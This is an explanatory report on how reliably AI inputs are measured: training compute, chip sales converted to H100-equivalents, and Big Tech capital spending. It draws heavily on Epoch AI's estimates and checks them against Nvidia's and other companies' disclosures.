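# Which AI input trends are measured well enough to be uncontested

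## What the inputs to AI are, and what makes a trend well measured

The inputs to artificial intelligence (AI) are the money, computer chips, calculations performed on those chips, algorithms and data that companies and researchers use to make AI systems. They do not include capabilities, which are the tasks a finished system can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists computing power ("compute"), algorithms and data as the three drivers of progress, and gives growth figures for them that range from about two to six times a year. Growth rates based on company accounts look the same on a chart as those based on educated guesses about training runs that no company has described.

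Many of these series come from one nonprofit research institute, Epoch AI. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers and now keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centers, according to its *Making sense of AI*. Its income comes from donors, chiefly the foundation Open Philanthropy, and from contracts with clients that include large AI companies. Its *Our Funding* also discloses investments in semiconductor and AI stocks.

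### From money to trained models

The first input to AI is money, which buys chips. Chip makers seldom publish how many AI chips they have sold, so analysts often estimate sales from revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip series takes the quarterly revenue of Nvidia, the largest seller, splits it among chip models and divides each model's share by its estimated price. Sometimes a company discloses the numbers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation for $100 billion outside China, or about $25,000 each.

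Chips differ in speed, so a plain count of them is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts therefore convert each type into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same rated performance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* bases the conversion on each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, which are calculations on short, low-precision numbers. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) equates one H100 with about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. The 1.3 million Trainium2 chips that it places in two Amazon data centers therefore come to roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents. The unit is based on chip specifications and does not measure how much work the chips do in practice.

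The unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP/s is a speed.) Training compute is the total FLOP in a model's final training run. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page describes two main ways to estimate it when a developer has not published it. One multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the rated speed and utilization, which is the fraction of rated speed that a real run achieves, typically 30 to 50 percent. For example, OpenAI reported 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100 for ImageGPT, an image model it trained in 2020. At the V100's rated speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 30 percent, this comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

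The other method calculates the number of operations from the model's design. A language model performs about two FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each piece of text it processes, and about four more when the training procedure works backwards through the model to correct it. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × pieces of text × passes over the data. A model with 100 billion parameters that processes 10 trillion pieces of text once needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the details, because the method doesn't require a guess about utilization.

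Training compute in this sense excludes experiments, abandoned runs and the compute used to answer users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes most of AI companies' compute spending to research and development, so these exclusions matter. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the companies with the most advanced models, together used only 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025. Chip sales and the largest training runs can therefore grow at different rates for years.

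Algorithms and data, the last inputs in the chain, determine what a given amount of compute achieves. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better algorithms and data cut the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability. If a model from 2026 matches one from 2025 with a third of the compute, efficiency has risen threefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which scores higher than GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) calculates both algorithmic efficiency and the rise in capability when compute is held fixed. Better text raises efficiency, and training on more text also takes more FLOP, by the formula above.

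Some authors multiply the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency to get the growth in effective compute, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts at about 10 times a year. Any error in the compute or efficiency figures carries over into the result.

### Levels, growth rates and extrapolations

Authors quote growth as a yearly factor or as a doubling time. The doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly factor. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of the leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020, which is a doubling every 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. A factor of 2.5 corresponds to a doubling every nine months. A small change in the doubling time can mean a large change in the yearly factor. For example, a quantity that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 8 in a year, compared with 4 if it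 doubles every six months.

A level is a quantity at one date, such as Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. A growth rate compares levels at two or more dates. An extrapolation extends that rate into future years. Confidence in one does not transfer to the others. If every estimate in a series is half the true value, all the levels are wrong but the growth rate is right. A company's exact figure for this year is a reliable level, but calculating a reliable growth rate also requires an equally good figure for an earlier year.

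Extrapolations can fail even when the underlying measurements are sound. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of new AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Extending the 2023 rate for two more years would have predicted 36-fold growth, but actual growth was about sixfold. Small differences in assumptions can also change a projection greatly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says in its summary that the compute for the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030, but its main text says that compute would grow roughly 3,000-fold if the present trend continued. Fivefold annual growth gives a 125-fold increase after three years and a 3,125-fold increase after five, so a two-year difference in how long the trend runs is enough to produce the gap.

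### Four tests

A trend is well measured to the extent that there are direct records of it, an independent method gives a similar answer, the definition has stayed the same, and the error is small compared with the growth.

A direct record is a figure from someone in a position to know, such as a line in company accounts, a public disclosure, or a specification sheet. One example is Nvidia's revenue from data-center computing, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. Google does not disclose how many of its own AI chips it installs, so Epoch AI estimates the number from what Broadcom, Google's design partner, has said about its revenue, press reports about Google's share of that revenue, and a model of what each chip costs to make. Developers have published the training compute for some AI models, but for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, Epoch AI relies on secondhand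 reports of the hardware and the length of the training run. A single trend can combine direct records with estimates, as when analysts divide recorded revenue by an estimated price to get a number of chips.

An independent measurement matters because a method cannot be used alone to test the assumptions it relies on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of a mercury thermometer, which relies on the assumption that mercury expands with heat. Using it to test whether things expand with heat looks circular, but calibrating it against a gas thermometer that works on another principle removes the circularity.

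Chip counts can be checked in a similar way. Epoch AI used revenue and prices to estimate 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell chips through October 2025. Huang disclosed figures of 4 million and 3 million. Agreement to within about 15 percent is good for a quantity that grows so fast, but the Hopper comparison is weaker evidence because Epoch AI had already raised its price assumptions for 2024 and 2025 partly in light of Huang's Hopper figure. Estimates for Huawei's 910C chip agree less well. You and colleagues found 2025 estimates of 653,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis, 350,000 from the brokerage Bernstein and about 300,000 from Bloomberg. They settled on about 600,000 because SemiAnalysis gave far more detail. That may well be the best choice, but it depends on their judgment of the sources, and the other two estimates don't confirm it.

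Some second methods of estimating an input are not independent. When other details are scarce, Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its scores on standard tests, and it warns users to exclude those entries from any study of how compute affects scores.

Differences in definition are harder to notice. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a "frontier model" is one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released, while the fivefold yearly trend follows the top five language models. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the criterion for the frontier label was clarified in May 2025. "AI compute" may mean the chips sold in a quarter, which have grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, or the total stock of chips, which has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Even for the same stock in the same year, the growth rate depends on how capacity is measured.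 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives one-year growth of 2.6 times for capacity in 8-bit operations and 4.6 times for the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Both figures can be right, but a reader who takes one from last year and the other from this year will see an acceleration that did not occur.

The FLOP has a weakness of this sort, because Epoch AI counts an operation on a short number the same as one on a long number. Developers typically trained with 32-bit numbers before 2019 and have since moved to shorter formats, which chips process faster, so an operation in a recent run is not quite equivalent to one in an older run.

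### How much error a trend can bear

The size of an error matters only relative to how fast the quantity grows. Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if there is a 90 percent probability that the true value lies within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" if within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" if within a factor of about 31. In a series that grows fivefold a year, an error of a factor of 3, which would be unacceptable in most fields, equals about eight months of growth, and a factor of 31 equals a little over two years.

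Suppose the earlier value in such a series is exact, but the latest may be too high or too low by a factor of 2. Over one year, the true growth could then be anywhere from 2.5 to 10 times. Over five years, the series has grown 3,125-fold, and the same error changes the yearly growth factor by a factor of only about 1.15, the fifth root of 2.

| Years between the two values | Lowest yearly growth | Highest yearly growth |
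|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5× | 10× |
| 2 | 3.5× | 7.1× |
| 3 | 4.0× | 6.3× |
| 5 | 4.35× | 5.7× |
| 10 | 4.7× | 5.4× |

If the earlier value is just as doubtful, the errors can combine, and the five-year range widens to between 3.8 and 6.6 times a year. In practice analysts fit a line through many models rather than two, which reduces the effect of unrelated errors because some estimates are too high and others too low. It does not correct a mistake that all the recent estimates share, such as a wrong assumption about how long undisclosed training runs last.

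A long trend can therefore be well established even when its most recent stretch is almost unknown, and arguments about AI are often about that recent stretch. Whether growth sped up or slowed down last year depends on one or two intervals, where an error of a factor of 2 is larger than most of the changes anyone would look for. Epoch AI has this problem even with chip sales, which are comparatively well recorded. It finds some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but none that is statistically significant, and notes that a lull between chip generations could produce the same pattern.

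A bias in the estimates distorts a growth rate only if the bias changes over time. If an analyst assumes 30 percent utilization for every training run and the true figure is always 40 percent, every estimate is a quarter too low, but the ratio between any two is correct. If true utilization instead rose from 30 to 50 percent over five years while the analyst kept assuming 30 percent, measured growth of 5 times a year would correspond to real growth of about 5.5 times a year. More years of data will not remove this error if the drift continues.

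### Well measured is not the same as uncontested

Critics usually need a count of their own to dispute an existing one. Epoch AI describes its database of more than 3,700 AI models as the largest of its kind and its chip estimates as the most complete public picture of the world's AI compute. Both claims are plausible, and if they are true, few outsiders have the data to find a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits Epoch AI for its chart of training compute, and *From AGI to ASI* also cites Epoch AI for compute trends, so their agreement adds little evidence.

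Controversy can be a sign that more than one group has tried to measure something. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ severalfold, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the apparent gain may come from growing compute budgets rather than a steady flow of new inventions. People also argue over figures that are well measured. A company's capital spending appears in its audited annual accounts, and analysts can accept the total while disagreeing about how much of it pays for AI.

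## Capital spending by the largest technology companies

Four American companies pay for much of the world's AI computing: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Their capital spending, or capex, is the money they put into land, buildings, servers and other things they will use for years. It is the best-documented input to AI, mainly because the law requires companies to report it.

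### How the figures enter the public record

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must file quarterly accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. One line, usually called "purchases of property and equipment", gives the cash the company paid for long-lived assets. An outside accounting firm audits the annual report. Quarterly figures get a lighter review, and Alphabet labels its own "unaudited".

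Named executives are legally responsible for the capital spending figures their companies report. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, signed the company's 2025 results filing under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 (Alphabet, 2026). Executives who knowingly certify a false report can go to prison, and shareholders can sue over misstatements. Executives don't have to certify the number of chips in a data center or the length of a training run.

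Companies also attach standard electronic tags to the lines of their accounts, so outsiders can collect comparable figures with software. Epoch AI uses these tags to calculate that the combined capital spending of the four companies and Oracle, a smaller cloud company, grew by 72 percent a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025. The 90 percent confidence interval of 66 to 78 percent reflects how closely the quarterly totals follow a smooth curve, not doubt about the totals.

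### Money spent, plans and forecasts

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had about $410 billion in capital spending in 2025. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion, and Amazon and Microsoft together spent about $246 billion. Meta spent $72.2 billion, up from $39.2 billion in 2024. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) puts the four companies' spending in the third quarter of 2025 at more than $114 billion, up 76 percent from a year earlier.

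Spending has risen further in 2026. The table gives Alphabet's cash purchases in billions of dollars. The figures come from the accounts Alphabet (2026) published in July, except the latest quarter's, which comes from ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026).

| Quarter | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 17.2 | 35.7 |
| April–June | 22.4 | 44.9 |
| July–September | 24.0 | 51.4 |
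| October–December | 27.9 | not yet reported |

Alphabet thus spent $132 billion in nine months, about twice as much as in the same months of 2025. Microsoft spent $118.1 billion over the same period, including $45.2 billion in the latest quarter, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Amazon spent $44.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 76 percent more than a year earlier, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*. Goldman (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, puts the combined spending of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta at more than $130 billion for that quarter, which implies that Meta spent at least $18 billion.

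Many of the published totals are for planned spending. In April 2026 the four companies planned to spend up to $725 billion in total that year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. By late October the total was about $750 billion, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*.

| Company | Plan for 2026 as of April ($ billion) | Plan for 2026 as of October ($ billion) |
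|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 180–190 | 195–205 |
| Amazon | about 200 | about 220 |
| Microsoft | about 190 | 170–175 |
| Meta | up to 145 | about 150 |

(Amazon's April figure is what remains of the $725 billion after subtracting the other three.)

Companies have revised these plans by about a tenth within the year, both up and down. Alphabet first planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion, according to its *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript*, and has since added $20 billion. Microsoft cut its plan from $190 billion to $175 billion in July. It now expects to spend about $170 billion, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026). Alphabet would have to spend between $63 billion and $73 billion in the last three months of 2026 to reach its new range, well above its quarterly record.

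Analysts' forecasts are even less certain. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* reports that Alphabet has said only that its spending will rise significantly that year. Forecasts can be wrong even when the quarter has already ended. Analysts expected Microsoft to report $50.7 billion for July to September, but the actual figure was 11 percent lower.

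### What the total does not measure

Capital spending includes things that have little to do with AI. Amazon's total covers warehouses and robots for its retail business, although Platformonomics notes that Amazon now publishes a separate figure for its cloud division. At the other three companies, nearly all the money goes to data centers, but those data centers also run e-mail, search, video and ordinary business software.

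The companies also define capital spending differently, mainly in how they treat finance leases, which are long rentals that accounting rules treat as purchases on credit. Microsoft counts the full value of new finance leases, plus equipment it has received but not yet paid for. Meta counts its lease repayments, and Alphabet counts only cash purchases, according to Epoch AI.

The growth rate of capital spending can vary greatly with the definition used. Microsoft's capital spending for July to September 2026 was $45.2 billion, 30 percent more than a year earlier. Its cash purchases were $39.4 billion, up 103 percent, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). Microsoft attributes the difference to paying for some equipment after receiving it and to finance leases making up a smaller part of the total, as reported in 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期*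 (2026). Alphabet's cash purchases rose by 114 percent in the same quarter. The two companies' headline figures therefore suggest that Alphabet's spending grew almost four times as fast as Microsoft's, although their cash purchases grew at similar rates. Cash purchases are also an imperfect measure, since they include payments for equipment delivered earlier. Epoch AI avoids the inconsistency by counting cash purchases plus new finance leases for all five companies.

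Even Epoch AI's version of the total excludes operating leases, which accounting rules treat more like ordinary rent. It also excludes some data centers that technology companies use but do not own. A company can form a joint venture with outside investors and rent a data center that the venture builds. The construction cost may then appear only in the venture's accounts, while the technology company reports rent over many years.

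Companies also rent computing capacity from each other. Alphabet warned in July that it was renting expensive cloud capacity because it was short of its own (S&P Global, 2026). Meta has signed large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips. Alphabet's capital spending includes the servers Meta rents from Google, so the four-company total is right even though the split between companies is misleading. The total leaves out servers that Meta rents from CoreWeave.

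The largest technology companies have committed large sums to future rent and purchases. Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026) found that the largest cloud companies had committed more than $700 billion to data-center leases that had not yet begun. Microsoft and Meta had each added nearly $50 billion in a single quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet alone lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some of which run past 2031. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that seven technology companies keep roughly $3 trillion of AI commitments off their balance sheets. These sums probably overlap, and the companies will pay them over many years, so adding them to one year's capital spending would be a mistake.

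Finally, changes in spending reflect prices as well as the amount of equipment bought. Meta raised its spending plan in April partly because components had become more expensive. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said higher memory and storage costs contributed to its latest quarterly figure. If a company spends 30 percent more while prices rise by 20 percent, it gets about 8 percent more equipment. Newer chips have the opposite effect because they deliver more computing per dollar.

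### Microsoft's filing, line by line

Microsoft publishes a more detailed breakdown of its property and equipment than most of its rivals. The notes to its accounts list land, buildings, improvements to leased property, furniture, and a combined category for servers, network equipment and software for internal use. Epoch AI compared these balances at the start and end of the second half of 2025 and found that the original cost of the property and equipment Microsoft owned or held under finance leases had risen by $68 billion. Servers and related equipment accounted for 57 percent of the increase (about $39 billion), buildings for 39 percent (about $27 billion), and the other categories for about $3 billion.

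This increase differs from Microsoft's capital spending in those six months, which was about $65 billion by Epoch AI's definition. Microsoft's unpaid bills for equipment also rose by about $16 billion, which added assets without a payment, and it retired about $13 billion of old assets. The increase is therefore $65 billion plus $16 billion minus $13 billion, or $68 billion.

Most of the retired assets were probably servers, which wear out faster than buildings. If all of them were servers, Microsoft acquired about $52 billion of computing equipment out of $81 billion in total, or 64 percent, so the true share is probably between 57 and 64 percent. That range roughly matches Microsoft's statements to investors, in which it classed half its capital spending as short-lived assets, mainly processors, in the first of those two quarters and about two-thirds in the second.

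None of these lines separates AI spending from other spending. The server line combines graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, with the general-purpose processors that run databases and office software, and the buildings hold both kinds of equipment. General-purpose processors also do some of the computing in AI systems, so even a split by type of chip would not isolate AI spending.

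By the latest quarter, short-lived assets had risen to about 75 percent of Microsoft's capital spending, or $34 billion of the $45.2 billion. That is a reasonable upper limit on what Microsoft spent on computing equipment for AI in those three months. The accounts give no lower limit. Microsoft spent about $17 billion on short-lived assets in the same quarter of 2025, so this spending nearly doubled in a year while the total rose by only 30 percent. Growth that fast is hard to explain without AI, even after allowing for higher memory prices and the replacement of old servers.

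Alphabet plans a similar split, with about 60 percent going to servers and 40 percent to data centers and networking equipment. At the midpoint of its planned spending range for 2026, servers would receive about $120 billion. But even a precise figure for AI servers would not show how much money supports the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites Google's statement that about half its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves many outside customers. At Meta, recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that users see, used about half the AI compute in mid-2025, according to outside estimates.

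### Checking the buyers against the seller

Nvidia's accounts are a check on the buyers' figures, because a large part of what cloud companies spend on AI becomes Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's data-center revenue, including networking equipment, was $115.2 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's AI sales have grown by about 70 percent a year since a sudden jump in 2023. The buyers' capital spending grew by 72 percent a year over nearly the same period. Because the two rates come from different companies' accounts, their agreement is good evidence that the growth in capital spending is largely due to AI equipment.

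Total capital spending is a poor guide to AI investment in 2023, because AI's share of the total must have risen sharply that year. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. The cloud companies' total capital spending took about three years to rise as much, counting from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Comparing these companies' capital spending with Nvidia's sales works better for growth rates than for dollar amounts. Nvidia also sells to CoreWeave, xAI and many other customers, while Alphabet and Amazon buy large numbers of chips they designed themselves. Nvidia may also record a sale to a server manufacturer well before a cloud company receives the finished machine.

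Adding the buyers' capital spending to Nvidia's revenue overstates total AI investment because it counts chip purchases twice. If Microsoft spends $1 billion on Nvidia chips, that $1 billion appears in both Microsoft's capital spending and Nvidia's revenue. If OpenAI then rents those chips from Microsoft, including its payments in the total would count the hardware again. Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill at $16 billion, and much of that pays for servers already included in cloud companies' capital spending.

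### The dispute over how long AI servers last

A company records capital spending as an asset and charges part of the cost against profit in each year of the asset's expected life. This charge is called depreciation. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet paid $44.9 billion for property and equipment and charged $7.1 billion in depreciation. Its purchases had doubled in a year, while depreciation had risen by 42 percent.

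Each company estimates that expected life itself. Microsoft spreads the cost of its servers over six years. Some investors, most famously Michael Burry, argue that AI chips lose most of their economic value within two or three years because faster ones keep arriving, and that longer schedules therefore overstate profits. Nvidia and the cloud companies reply that customers still use older chips for less demanding work.

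Suppose a company buys $6 billion of servers. It can spread the cost over six years, charging $1 billion a year against profit, or over three years, charging $2 billion a year. The shorter schedule lowers profit by $1 billion in each of the first three years and raises it by the same amount in each of the next three. Either way, the company pays the full $6 billion at the start, so the record of cash spent is the same even if the critics are right about profits.

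Recent prices support the companies' side. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which one would not expect if older chips were quickly becoming worthless. But the shortage could end, and the servers that companies bought in 2025 and 2026 have not yet been through a period of ample supply.

Estimates of useful life can still affect capital spending as Microsoft defines it, which includes finance leases. From July 2026 Microsoft assumes that its data centers and offices last 25 years instead of 15, and BTW Media notes that this changes how leases are classified as well as depreciation. A lease can qualify as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a building's life if the building lasts 15 years, but only 60 percent if it lasts 25, so some new leases may now count as ordinary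 rent and be left out of Microsoft's total. Finance leases became a smaller part of that total in the quarter the change took effect. The change may explain some of the gap between 30 percent growth in the headline figure and 103 percent growth in cash purchases, although Microsoft blamed late deliveries of rented capacity for spending less than it had forecast.

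## AI chips sold and data centers built

Companies' accounts show how much they spend on servers, but not how many AI chips they buy, so analysts count chips using the sellers' accounts. Nvidia's accounts matter most because its chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate, and because it reports its AI computing revenue separately every quarter.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

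Epoch AI starts with what Nvidia calls compute revenue, its data-center sales minus networking equipment. It rose from about $11 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 to $102 billion in the year to January 2025, and reached $111 billion in the nine months after that. These figures are close to direct records and need only small adjustments. Nvidia did not separate computing from networking in the earliest year, so Epoch AI assumed that computing made up 75 percent. Compute revenue also includes some software and cloud services, worth about $2 billion in 2024, so Epoch AI treats 95 to 99 percent of the total as hardware.

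Epoch AI next divides each quarter's revenue among chip generations. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives describe the mix when they present quarterly results. For example, they said that Blackwell chips brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and made up nearly 70 percent of compute revenue in the following quarter. For the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China, Epoch AI relies mainly on China's share of revenue. It sets sales of the L40, a minor data-center chip, to zero because it has so little information about them.

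Epoch AI then divides each generation's revenue by an estimated price. This is the weakest step, because the prices come from press reports and analysts who disagree. For the H100 and H200, the main Hopper chips, it uses $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. Blackwell is harder to price because most buyers get it in racks of 72 chips that also contain general-purpose processors and networking equipment. Analysts' estimates of the rack price run from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or about $36,000 to $49,000 per chip. After allowing for the other equipment, Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200, the first widely sold Blackwell chip.

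Blackwell revenue of $11 billion corresponds to about 300,000 chips at $37,000 each, a price near the middle of that range. The ends of the range give 262,000 and 333,000 chips.

### Checking the model against Nvidia's disclosure

The Nvidia totals that Jensen Huang disclosed cover sales outside China through October 2025. His slide listed 6 million Blackwell chips, but Nvidia had begun counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so Epoch AI halved the figure.

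| Chip generation | Epoch AI's model (millions) | Nvidia's disclosure (millions) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 | 4 | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 | 3 | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 | 7 | −2% |

The combined count is nearly right because the model counts too many Hopper chips and too few Blackwell chips. Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Moving the revenue from 0.3 million Hopper chips (roughly $9 billion) to Blackwell would add about 0.2 million Blackwell chips, half the Blackwell shortfall. Assumed prices that are slightly too high could explain the rest. The errors offset each other less in computing power, because Epoch AI rates a B200, a Blackwell chip, at about 2.5 H100s. The model's total is 10.7 million H100-equivalents, 7 percent below the 11.5 million implied by the disclosure.

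The dollar figures agree less well than the chip counts. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, while Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's accounts gives about $126 billion. Huang's numbers look heavily rounded. If the $126 billion is right and chips sold for $25,000 on average, Nvidia sold about 5 million. Huang is unlikely to have rounded that down to 4 million. Epoch AI considers an average of $30,000 more likely, which gives 4.2 million chips.

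Epoch AI made the price adjustment that weakens the Hopper comparison as a test after fixing a software error. In January 2026 it found that its code had been using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which made the chip count too low. With the bug fixed, the model produced more Hopper chips than Nvidia had apparently sold. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions, and the Hopper total ended up almost where it had been.

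The Blackwell comparison is a better test because Epoch AI did not adjust its estimate to close the 15 percent gap. An error of that size equals about two months of growth at recent rates. Neither comparison tests the timing of sales, because Huang gave only running totals. A growth rate depends on how many chips Nvidia sold in each quarter, and the evidence for those quarterly sales is Nvidia's revenue and Epoch AI's figures for chip prices.

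### Amazon, Google and the smaller sellers

Other companies' chips are harder to count than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes its Nvidia estimates as the most reliable and its estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips as the least.

Amazon rents out its Trainium chips through its cloud business and does not report quarterly revenue from them. Epoch AI therefore started with its estimate that about 1 million Trainium2 chips were running at the end of 2025 in two large data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic. It then had to guess how many were elsewhere. In one version of the calculation, it assumed that the two sites held 70 to 85 percent of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60 to 90 percent of all Trainium2 chips. That gives a total of about 1.9 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million.

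Epoch AI's first published estimate, in January 2026, was higher still, at about 2.5 million. Epoch AI wrote in a note in its data that it was relatively confident the total was over 2 million. In February Amazon announced that just over 1.4 million had "landed", and in March Epoch AI cut its estimate to 1.4 million. The original estimate had been too high by a factor of 1.8. Amazon's figure is also ambiguous, since "landed" could mean either delivered or running.

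The mistake had a small effect on the world total. The 1.1 million missing Trainium2 chips equal about 0.7 million H100s, or roughly 5 percent of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had counted by January 2026. A large error in one product can therefore leave the total nearly unchanged, as long as that product makes up a small part of the total and Nvidia's share stays high.

Google's Tensor Processing Units, or TPUs, are a bigger part of the total. Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, Google's design partner, which took in about $20 billion from AI chips in its 2025 fiscal year. Roughly 65 percent came from custom processors, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to Google. It estimates the price of each chip by adding Broadcom's profit margin to an estimate of what the chip costs to make. At a 60 percent margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.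 Epoch AI also considers margins of 50 and 65 percent plausible, which would make the price $2,000 or about $2,860.

Epoch AI must also decide which TPU versions Google was buying at each point, and changing that assumption led to its largest TPU revision. After experts commented on its model in January 2026, Epoch AI assumed that Google switches to new generations faster. Its estimate of TPU computing capacity rose by 36 percent, while its estimates of the number of chips and their total cost rose by only 5 and 3 percent. The v6e costs about 1.5 times as much as the older v5e but has more than four times the rated performance, so a dollar of Broadcom's revenue adds about three times as much computing capacity to the estimate when Epoch AI assigns it to the v6e instead of the v5e.

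TPUs account for more of the total each year. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s and twice the computing capacity shipped in the previous quarter. A 36 percent error in an estimate of that size would equal more than half a million H100s.

The smaller sellers vary widely in what they disclose. AMD said that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but it seldom separates them from its other data-center products, so Epoch AI can only estimate that they brought in between about $1.5 billion and $2.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Analysts dispute Huawei's sales. The U.S. Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000 AI chips for 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 800,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely within China.

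Cambricon, a much smaller Chinese company, publishes its unit sales, which were 117,436 in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,000 small chips meant for other devices, leaving 110,000 AI chips. Press reports are consistent with the company's 2024 figures. Cambricon's largest customer provided 79 percent of its revenue that year, and ByteDance, widely thought to be that customer, reportedly bought about 20,000 of the 25,000 chips Cambricon sold. But each of these chips has about a quarter of an H100's rated performance, so the best unit count in the series covers a tiny part of the world's computing power.

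Epoch AI leaves out several other makers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and some startups. It believes they account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, based on limited research into each company, industry estimates and the reasoning that a large new seller would have attracted attention.

### Growth of 3.3 or 2.5 times a year

In January 2026, Epoch AI published a growth rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022. In October, it published a rate of 2.5 times a year since 2024, which is a doubling every nine months.

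Epoch AI describes the 3.3 figure as the growth of total capacity, but it fitted that rate to the computing power sold each quarter. The later figure is based on the same quantity, so the two differ mainly in the period they cover. To get 3.3, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales from 2022 to 2025, which assumes that sales grew by the same factor every year. The 90 percent confidence interval is 2.7 to 4.1.

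Sales did not grow this steadily. Nvidia's barely rose during the second half of 2022. Total sales then grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 reached the market in volume and companies rushed to build capacity after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, according to Epoch AI. The growth rate of 3.3 times a year averages that surge with the slower years before and after it, while the rate of 2.5 leaves the surge out and is therefore a better guide to recent growth. The choice matters for forecasts because four more years at 3.3 times a year would multiply quarterly sales by about 119, compared with 39 at 2.5 times a year.

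Gaps in the early data may also have raised the older rate. Epoch AI's table begins with Nvidia alone, adds Google in late 2022, and adds Amazon, AMD and Huawei in 2024. When a company enters the table, its existing sales look like new growth. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because it estimates that the sellers missing before 2024 made up less than 10 percent of production at the start of that year. However, Amazon, AMD and Huawei account for about 25 percent of the computing power in the table for the first quarter of 2024.

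Nvidia's sales, which the table covers for the whole period, grew by a factor of about 2.9 a year between the second quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025. The total for all listed sellers grew by a factor of about 3.4 a year. The true rate is probably between the two, and both are well within Epoch AI's confidence interval.

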